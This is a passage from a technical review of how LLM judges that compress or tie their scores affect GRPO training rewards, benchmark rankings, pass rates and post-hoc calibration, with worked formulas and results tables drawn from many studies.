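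The cancellation also requires the judge's score to be the whole reward. If a developer adds the score to another reward, such as a test result, compression reduces the judge's influence on the total. Ceiling concentration doesn't cancel either, because it shrinks the score differences between good answers more than those between bad ones.

Near-collapse has the opposite effect to full collapse, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any small difference that remains. The table compares two groups of eight, using the population standard deviation.

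| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the 5 | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 4s and one 5 | 4.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven 1s and one 5 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

If one answer scores $\delta$ higher than the rest, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ and the others' is $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, regardless of the size of $\delta$. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation instead, which gives 2.47 and −0.35 for $G=8$, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates.

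The single extra point may be noise. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each one a 5 with probability 5% and a 4 otherwise. About a third of such groups will contain at least one 5, and each of those groups will update the model as strongly as a group with a real four-point difference. These random updates slow training but tend to average out over many prompts, unlike the effect of a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers.

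### Real differences and noise

The share of the training update that reflects quality depends on how much of the variance in the group's scores comes from real differences between the answers. This fraction is the weight $w$ in the shrinkage formula for human raters. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the answers' quality has a standard deviation of 0.9, 90% of the variance is real. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.1, only 10% is real, but after the division both groups carry the same total weight in the update.

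*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and tests it by leaving out the division. Results improved when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, but hardly changed when they were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a related proof that, other things being equal, cutting a prompt's reward variance to a quarter quadruples the minimum level of noise in its updates.

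One variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes what the training optimises. Without it, a 5 among seven 4s has an advantage of 0.875, a quarter of the 3.5 for a 5 among seven 1s. However, uniform compression no longer cancels out, so a judge that halves every difference between scores also halves every update. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division can shrink advantages by a factor of nearly three in groups of eight.

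A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch of prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's influence is then proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance. Compressing all rewards in the batch by the same factor still has no effect, but a group with nearly identical rewards has little influence.

### Discarding uniform groups

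Since the advantages in a uniform group are all zero, developers often discard these groups and train on the mixed ones. This avoids computing an empty update, although the model has already generated the answers. It also changes the sample. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, only about a third of its groups of eight answers will contain a success, and the average success rate in those groups is about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing answers with the average of such selected groups biases the advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

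Discarding could do more damage with a collapsed judge. In the example of eight equally good answers, it would remove the two-thirds of groups that the judge scored correctly and keep the remaining third, in which the judge gave a 5 by chance. A developer who then filled the batch with more groups of this kind would be training on noise.

Another way to use a uniform group is to add artificial failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers eight correct answers, each with a reward of 1. Adding one reward of 0 gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises this to 0.97. Larger advantages did not lead to better performance, however. The method makes sense when a reliable test has confirmed that all the answers are correct. If a judge has only given them all the top score, the method would reinforce good and bad answers equally.

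### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the ordinary training objective of raising the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises by a factor of ten.

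The result holds however accurate the rewards are, because accuracy depends only on how they order outputs. Razin and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting where every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that orders almost every pair wrongly. This can happen because a reward that scores one excellent output far above the others and orders the rest backwards is wrong about nearly every pair, but still trains the model towards an excellent output.

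Multiplying all rewards by a constant $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards before comparing them in experiments. The problem is therefore a judge that compresses scores unevenly, giving nearly equal scores to the answers the model is likely to write and very different scores only to answers the model hardly ever writes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which restores the size of the updates but also magnifies any noise in them.

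Razin and colleagues show that the same reward function can have high or low variance depending on the model being trained. A judge that gives different scores to a weak model's answers may therefore start giving its answers similar scores as the model improves.

### A constant judge as part of a reward

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested a reward that combined a judge's score with test results. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner model to write reasoning, which a second, frozen model uses to write code. The reward is

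$$R = 0.5X + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where $X$ is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, $s$ is a quality score for the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the uplift, meaning how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate compared with no reasoning.

Suppose a judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score, $c$. If $q$ is the success rate with a particular piece of reasoning and $q_0$ is the rate without any, the expected reward is

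$$0.5q + 0.5c(q - q_0) = 0.5(1 + c)q - 0.5cq_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it. The positive factor $0.5(1+c)$ does not change the order. The constant judge therefore adds no information to the test results.

Han and colleagues extend this conclusion to nearly constant scores, but that is doubtful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight pieces of reasoning in a group lead to working code and have the same positive uplift, and the judge scores seven of them 1.0 and the eighth 0.9. Only the judge's scores differ, yet the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

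In the experiment, the prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples. Han and colleagues compared it with a scorer they had trained on pieces of reasoning with and without deliberate errors. The table gives the percentage of problems solved over four coding benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B as the planner.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5 |
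| Test results only | 52.3 |
| Test results, with prompted judge × uplift | 51.5 |
| Test results, with trained scorer × uplift | 54.9 |
| Test results, with trained scorer but no uplift | 51.6 |

As the lemma predicts, the near-constant judge did about as well as test results alone, with a difference of nine out of 1,228 test items. The trained scorer helped, but it differed from the prompted judge in accuracy as well as in the spread of its scores. On held-out mathematics problems, it scored the correct reasoning above the flawed version 99% of the time. Even this scorer did not help when its score counted regardless of uplift, so a score that separates good reasoning from bad is not necessarily a useful reward.

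### Tie rates and the models that result

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured ties during GRPO training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. After training, a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models' answers.

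Their reward tie rate is the share of tied pairs within each group, averaged over groups. They also report the proportion of uniform groups. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54%, but it is not uniform, so it still produces an update.

The first experiment replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the trained models scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, they scored higher in only three of eight, although ties had fallen there too. Much of the weaker judge's extra spread may have been noise, which would explain this pattern. Most of the differences were small, and the largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557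 to 0.589.

Changes to the judging procedure had less predictable effects. In the usual procedure, the judge assessed one criterion at a time and wrote a critique before giving its verdict. Each row of the table shows the figures before and after one change.

| Change | Judge, trained model and subject | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Public benchmark | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
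| All criteria at once | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| All criteria at once | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.306 |
| No critique | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| Critique after verdict | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% → 43.7% | 7.3% → 12.6% | 0.140 → 0.153 | 0.266 → 0.275 |

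These are the most striking cases rather than a typical sample. In the third row, ties doubled and more than a third of the groups became uniform, yet the trained model was just as good. The remaining groups may have contained enough information to train on, or the lost differences may have been unimportant. In the last row, the model improved even though ties increased. Judging all the criteria at once usually also made the judge less accurate, so the lower scores in the first two rows may not be due to ties. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single training run per setting, while the test scores are averages over several runs.

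Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgments do not always produce better models, and their data show that fewer ties do not always do so either. The tie rate is still a useful warning, because the model would learn nothing if the judge gave all the responses within each group the same score.

### Rewards designed to vary

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) designed rewards so that answers to the same question would rarely tie. They trained Qwen3-14B on questions about the heart, using six answers per question, and GPT-OSS-120B judged each rubric criterion separately. They dropped questions with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics produce few distinct rewards.

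One of their rewards is

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the share of points earned, less a penalty for harmful content, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The other gives up to 15 points for the share of criteria met and a bonus of 5 for a perfect answer. The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out questions.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
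| None (base model) | 0.362 |
| Earlier method, weighted share of criteria | 0.396 |
| Earlier method, one overall rating | 0.412 |
| New reward with perfection bonus | 0.498 |
| New reward with rubric-size bonus | 0.502 |

The gains are large, but variance does not adequately explain them. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the rubric-size bonus strengthens learning from complex questions. But $n$ is the same for every answer to a question, so the bonus multiplies all the rewards in a group by the same number. The division in their version of GRPO cancels both this multiplier and the factor of 20. Only the penalty and the exponent of 1.2 remain, and the exponent bends the scale only slightly. The earlier weighted-share reward also gave partial credit, so it should have had a similar number of ties.

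The difference might come from how the rewards weight the criteria, or from chance variation between training runs. The significance tests cover variation between questions but not between runs. The same model judged answers in both training and evaluation, which could favour answers that suit its preferences. A clinician rated 61% of 56 answers from the best model acceptable, but did not rate the other models' answers.

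Letting the judge see the whole group is a more direct way to separate similar answers. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of machine translation often gave several candidates the top score when scoring each one separately. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the candidates together, its average ranking accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on sets with human labels, and its accuracy on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms rose from 51% to 89%. As with *TrustJudge*'s accuracy figures, part of the gain comes from breaking ties.

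Yang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to score candidates in groups and used it to train a translation model of the same size. Over seven language pairs, the model improved on its score before reinforcement learning by an average of 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to scoring the candidates together.

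### Two judges and the removal of disputed answers

Expected scores also break ties, but an experiment with two judges suggests that breaking ties isn't enough. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with eight answers per question. They calculated each judge's expected score on a scale of 1 to 5 and averaged the two, giving slightly more weight to the judge whose probabilities were less spread out. In some runs, they also treated an answer as disputed if the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. A disputed answer received the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, which made its advantage zero.

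| Reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, expected scores | 0.330 |
| Both, whole-number scores, disputed answers neutralised | 0.295 |
| Both, expected scores, disputed answers neutralised | 0.364 |

Expected scores from two judges were no better than one judge's ordinary ratings until the researchers neutralised the disputed answers. This supports the objection that extra spread can be noise. But expected scores did much better than whole numbers when disputed answers were neutralised in both versions, which suggests that the finer differences were useful once the least reliable scores were removed. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, but the method combining expected scores with neutralised disputes still came first when a model from another company graded them.

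The results may depend heavily on chance. With a different pair of judges, on a subset of 1,000 questions, the trained model scored 0.314 with no answers neutralised, 0.273 with 2% neutralised, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. The large drop at 2% and the gain at 5% are hard to explain unless scores vary a good deal between training runs. On science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

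Disagreement between judges can also be systematic. In further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed answers. The filter compares the judges' ratings without adjusting for severity, so it mostly removed answers on which GPT-4o-mini had been especially lenient. Adjusting for each judge's average rating first would show which disagreements remained.

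## Effects on benchmark rankings

A benchmark is more forgiving of ties than training is, because it averages the judge's scores over hundreds of prompts before ranking the models.

In the simplest design, every model answers the same prompts, the judge scores each answer, and the benchmark ranks the models by average score. Other benchmarks compare every model's answers with those of one fixed model, called the baseline or anchor. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses this second design with 500 difficult prompts from users of Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each answer with the baseline's twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate, and resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

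*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) has a judge score both answers from 0 to 10, then converts a lead of $d$ points into a win probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.3d})$, so equal scores count as half a win. A lead of 3 points gives a win probability of 71%, but if the judge compresses that lead to 0.9 points, the probability falls to 57%. Uniform compression moves every win rate towards 50% but usually leaves the models in the same order.

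### How many items a compressed judge needs

Compression can still make the order harder to detect. Suppose that model A's answers are better than model B's by $\Delta$ points on average, and that the difference between their scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of $s$. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

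$$n = 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, this is 196 prompts.

A judge with a calibration slope of $b$ reports a true gap of $\Delta$ as $b\Delta$. If compression also shrinks $s$ to $bs$, the two factors cancel and 196 prompts are still enough. But if $s$ stays at 1, the required number of prompts rises by a factor of $1/b^2$. With a slope of 0.3, the benchmark would then need about 2,180 prompts, or 11 times as many.

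Most judges probably fall between these two cases. Some of the variation between prompts comes from real differences in how well the models did, and this part shrinks along with the gap. The judge's random errors may not shrink. If the two parts have variances $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ before compression, then

$$n \propto \frac{b^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{b^2} = \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{b^2}$$

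so compression raises the cost of the judge's own noise only. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of the proportions. Generating new answers to the same questions changed a model's score by 1.6 to 3.1 times as much, in standard deviations, as judging the same answers again. If these were the only sources of variation, the judge's noise would make up between 9% and 28% of the variance. A slope of 0.3 would then require two to four times as many prompts, not 11.

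For the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's essay study, the measured slopes would imply needing 5 to 12 times as many items if the noise stayed fixed. Correcting the slopes for errors in the human scores lowers that factor to about 2 to 5.

### When more items do not help

A judge that compresses scores unevenly, for example by having a ceiling, can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that all of model A's answers deserve an 8, while half of model B's deserve a 10 and half a 7. B is better on average, by 8.5 to 8. If the judge gives an 8 to every answer that deserves 8 or more, A will average 8 and B will average 7.5. Adding prompts won't correct this order, and will make it look more certain.

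*Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a study of research mathematics, shows how well judges can rank items despite a ceiling effect. Each problem had five correct solutions, one written by a person, and five incorrect ones. Each judge scored every solution 64 times, and the average was the final score. Only the Qwen3 judges showed a ceiling effect, and it was stronger in the larger model.

| Judge | Correct solution scores above incorrect one | Top-ranked solution is correct | Correct solutions found in top five |
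|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8% | 61.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The larger Qwen judge separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as the smaller GPT-OSS judge, and its top five included more correct solutions than any other judge's. But both Qwen judges were worse at ranking a correct solution first, where a score ceiling should do the most harm. Averaging 64 scores probably helped them a good deal by breaking ties that a single run would have left.

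The study also scored the solutions with two other prompts, one using a 0–7 scale and one using a yes-or-no verdict on correctness. For each GPT-OSS judge, the rankings from the three prompts correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Even the yes-or-no verdicts produced nearly the same order, because 64 of them have 65 possible averages. However, the study ranked solutions to a problem rather than models. It also ran this check only on the judges without a ceiling, so it doesn't show that the Qwen rankings would be equally stable.

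### Separability

Li and colleagues measure how well a benchmark distinguishes models by its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. They compared Arena-Hard-Auto with MT-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 80 two-part questions on which a judge typically scores answers from 1 to 10. On 20 leading models of early 2024, separability was 22.6% for MT-Bench and 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, but their rank correlations with human preferences were close, at 0.90 for MT-Bench and 0.93 for Arena-Hard-Auto. MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but its scores were not precise enough to establish that most of the differences were real.

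Score collapse may have contributed to MT-Bench's low separability, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because MT-Bench also had easier questions and only 160 answers per model, compared with 1,000 verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto. A consistently biased judge can achieve high separability too, so Li and colleagues also measure agreement with human rankings.

Requiring that two models' 95% intervals not overlap is stricter than testing the difference between their scores. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while a test of the difference requires 2.8. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, the overlap rule separated 155 of 378 model pairs, and a paired test corrected for multiple comparisons separated 154. Neither method separated any two of the top five models in the main set, whose scores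 ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%. Because *AusClinBench* scores answers by fixed rules and uses no judge, these results show that a benchmark with only about 136 items per model can fail to separate models even when no scores have collapsed.

Benchmark designers also use separability to choose test items. *EffiEval* (2025) selects 100-item subsets of large benchmarks, and these had higher separability than random subsets on all four benchmarks tested. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, instead recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers, because the uncertainty from repeated judging was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

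A poor choice of anchor can cause a similar loss of information in a benchmark. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest anchor, o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compared. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible comparisons. The correlation was 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model.

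A prompt distinguishes two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 such prompts. Only 45% to 61% of prompts qualified, depending on the anchor, so the benchmark would need 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total. With an average anchor, using the size of each win as well as its direction reduced the requirement from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

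### Composite scores

Many benchmarks combine several criteria into one weighted score. A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on its weight and on how much its scores differ between models. If every model gets an 8 for safety, then safety adds the same amount to every total and does not affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

Partial collapse can also change which model ranks first. In this example, accuracy and safety each make up half of the total score, and the judge moves every safety score 90% of the way towards 8.

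| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Total | Compressed safety | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.55 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 7.85 |

When a judge compresses its safety scores into a narrow range, safety counts for less in the overall score than intended. Model B can then beat model A overall, even though the judge still ranks A above B on safety and scores accuracy correctly. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation across models would restore the intended weights, but it would also magnify noise in a criterion on which the models hardly differ, as the same division does in GRPO.

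*BenGER* scores German legal case solutions on ten criteria. Seven of them carry 90 of the 100 points, and ranking the 12 models on those seven alone gives the same order as the full ranking. The other three criteria are worth only 10 points in total and would rarely change the order, so the identical rankings are not evidence that scores on those three collapsed.

### Pass marks

Score collapse affects results based on a fixed pass mark more than it affects rankings, because passing depends on where the scores lie, not only on their order. Suppose the pass mark is 50 out of 100, and two models' answers have true average scores of 60 and 55, each with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores are normally distributed, 75% and 63% of the answers pass. A judge that moves every score 70% of the way towards 60 would pass 99% and 97%. The order of the models is unchanged, but the judge has in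 effect lowered the pass mark to 27.

A judge's severity has a similar effect. *BenGER* uses a pass mark of 50, following German law examinations. On its published exam cases, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49.7 points and passed 46% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 45.9 and passed 30%. A judge that scored four points lower could therefore cut a middling model's pass rate by about a third without changing the ranking. Changing the allowed score range can also shift scores, as the experiment with Arena-Hard prompts showed.

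A judge whose average score is right can still make many pass–fail errors. On 45 solutions that people also graded, the average score from *BenGER*'s main judge differed from the human average by only 0.01 points, but the judge agreed only moderately with the human graders on which solutions passed (kappa = 0.60).

### When criteria collapse into one another

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of collapse on Arena-Hard-Auto. Their judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion verdicts, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that added squares and products. The table shows how much of the variance neither formula explained, and how often the program recorded "no preference"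 because it could not read a judge's verdict on a criterion.

| Judge | Unexplained variance | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

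Some of this variance is not error, because the judges were prompted to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, which a single set of weights cannot reproduce. The unreadable verdicts also created artificial ties, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Still, GPT-4o-mini's result shows that the criteria can explain most of the overall verdict under the same rubric.

Scores on the different criteria were also highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges didn't treat the criteria as distinct, but there are other possible reasons. The models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much stronger model may well be better on every criterion. The rubric also stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which directly links those two criteria.

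Collapse between criteria and score collapse can each occur without the other. A judge that scores three answers 1, 3 and 5 on every criterion uses the whole scale, but its criteria are redundant. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 4 on every criterion, with occasional 5s that fall on different answers for different criteria, its scores have collapsed but its criteria are not redundant. When two criteria always get identical scores, changing their relative weights does not change the composite score. When the scores on one criterion collapse, that criterion has less influence on the composite, and the ranking depends on the other criteria.

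Arena-Hard-Auto uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the judge's verdicts into Elo-style scores. After this conversion, the weighted sum of criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, and Feuer and colleagues argue that this creates a false impression of certainty. The conversion hides any circular preferences the judge has by placing all the models on one scale, and the final ranking doesn't show which criteria decided it.

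But averaging alone would produce much of the improvement in fit. Suppose the unexplained part of each verdict has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaged over 500 prompts, that part has a standard deviation of only about 0.045 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the unexplained part accounts for less than 1% of the variance between models. Each set also had only 10 to 12 models, so a formula with five criteria could fit them closely by chance. The 99.8% is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right. When the judges assessed each criterion separately, the scores changed greatly but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

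### Whether the order survives

Several other studies found stable rankings despite differences in how judges use the scale. *BenGER*'s six judges differed in strictness, but the main judge's rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with those of the other five. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which tests memory systems for scientific work, found correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 among three judges. It still advises against ranking one system above another when their scores are within one or two points on its 10-point scale. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, stronger judges generally gave lower scores, but capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, and disagreed most about the middle of the ranking.

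These results mostly show that judges agree with one another, possibly because they share a bias. Their agreement with people is often weaker. Lushtaku and colleagues ranked 20 strong models from Chatbot Arena using 100 English prompts. Most judges' rankings had correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking, but the uncertainty was large (one interval ran from 0.29 to 0.92). In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the correlation with human rankings was typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

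*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides the best test of whether ties are to blame. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models, each with a human vote. Reversed verdicts counted as ties. For the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, the last column shows how many each judge could not reliably put in the human order, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

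| Judge | Ties | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 0.67 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 0.89 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 0.17 | 16 |

Luna had the most ties and produced by far the worst ranking, but Opus had the fewest ties and produced a worse ranking than Haiku. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to settle 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight of the pairs needed more than 25 human votes. Luna's main problem was a strong preference for Anthropic's models, which more verdicts would not correct. It ran with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed. The human votes are an imperfect standard because each contest had only one vote and voters may reward style over correctness.

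Judges can also exaggerate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred cleaned-up code to raw decompiler output, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times the rater's. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, so either the judge or the rater could be wrong about the size of the gap.

A judge with compressed scores can probably still rank models that are far apart, while close models are hard to rank even with a good judge. The clearest wrong rankings so far seem to come from judges' preferences for particular models rather than from collapse. Sunkavalli's severity test found no reliable reversals, though it ranked judges rather than models. But these studies compare judges that differ in many ways at once. Benchmark designers could isolate the effect of collapse by rounding or capping a good judge's scores and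 ranking the models again.

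## Trials of calibration and distribution matching

Developers can also correct a judge's scores afterwards without changing the judge, which researchers call post-hoc calibration. Most methods need anchor items, which both the judge and humans have scored. Some methods convert each printed score into a new one. Others adjust the probabilities behind the score, which requires access to those probabilities or to repeated samples.

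### Converting the printed score

Linear rescaling gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. If the judge's mean and standard deviation are $m_J$ and $s_J$ and the human ones are $m_H$ and $s_H$, a judge score $x$ becomes

$$m_H + \frac{s_H}{s_J}(x - m_J)$$

In the earlier example of ten responses, the judge's mean was 3.6, the human mean was 3.0, and the human standard deviation was 2.89 times the judge's. A judge score of 3 therefore becomes 1.27, and a 4 becomes 4.15.

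Quantile mapping is meant to match the whole distribution of human scores. Test designers call it equipercentile equating and use it to make different versions of an exam comparable. It finds the proportion of judge scores at or below $x$, then looks up the human score with the same proportion at or below it, which gives $F_H^{-1}(F_J(x))$. In the example, 40% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 40% of the human scores are 2 or lower, so a 3 becomes a 2. All of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, so a 4 becomes a 5. The resulting mean of 3.8 is too high. Test designers usually start from the middle of each block of tied scores instead. The judge's 3s fill the lowest 40%, so their middle is the 20% point. The human scores change from 1 to 2 at that point, so a 3 becomes 1.5. By the same method, a 4 becomes 4.0.

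Isotonic regression uses paired judge and human scores to find the non-decreasing map from judge scores to human scores with the smallest squared error. It starts with the average human score for each judge score. If a higher judge score has a lower average, it pools the two groups. For example, if four items the judge scored 7 have a human average of 5, and twelve it scored 8 have a human average of 4, all sixteen get 4.25.

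| Correction | A 3 becomes | A 4 becomes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1.40 |
| Linear rescaling | 1.27 | 4.15 | 0.54 |
| Quantile mapping, top of each block | 2 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Quantile mapping, middle of each block | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

### The limit on breaking ties

None of these corrections can separate items that share a printed score. Let $s(a)$ and $s(b)$ be the judge's scores for two items, and let $g$ be any function of the score, whether a straight line or a neural network. If $s(a) = s(b)$, then $g(s(a)) = g(s(b))$, so the items are still tied. If $g$ is strictly increasing, it also keeps every other pair in the same order, so rank correlations don't change. A function that is flat in places, as isotonic regression fits often are, can add ties.

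The same argument sets a minimum for the error. A map's error is lowest when it assigns all the items with a given judge score their average human score, and the remaining error is the variance of the human scores among those items. In the example, that variance is 0.25 for the 3s and 0.67 for the 4s. It averages 0.50 across all the items, which isotonic regression has already reached.

The only way to reproduce the human distribution exactly in this example is to split the ties at random, turning two of the judge's four 3s into 1s and the other two into 2s. This doubles the expected squared error to 1.0.

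Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a judge's scores collapsed when they replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, which gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. No conversion of those scores could have recovered the lost distinctions, and Zhang and Yang call recalibrating a constant "vacuous". The new version's lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, however, and rewording the scoring prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the old version's.

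A correction can break ties if it uses information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds response length, which improved the ranking in its experiments. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a study of essay scores from 18 models, suggests that teachers score a few dozen essays per prompt, fit a combination of model score and essay length to their scores, and review any essay with an extreme predicted score. It also warns that adding length partly copies the human raters' preference for long essays.

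### The cost of matching the spread

On Sunkavalli's anchor essays, matching the judge's scores to the human distribution left larger errors than a straight-line adjustment. The gap depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the judge's scores are rescaled linearly to match the human mean and variance $V$, the average squared error is $V + V - 2rV$, or $2V(1-r)$. The line that minimizes squared error has an error of $V(1-r^2)$, but its predictions have only $r$ times the human standard deviation.

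| Correlation | Error after matching the spread | Error of the best line |
|---|---|---|
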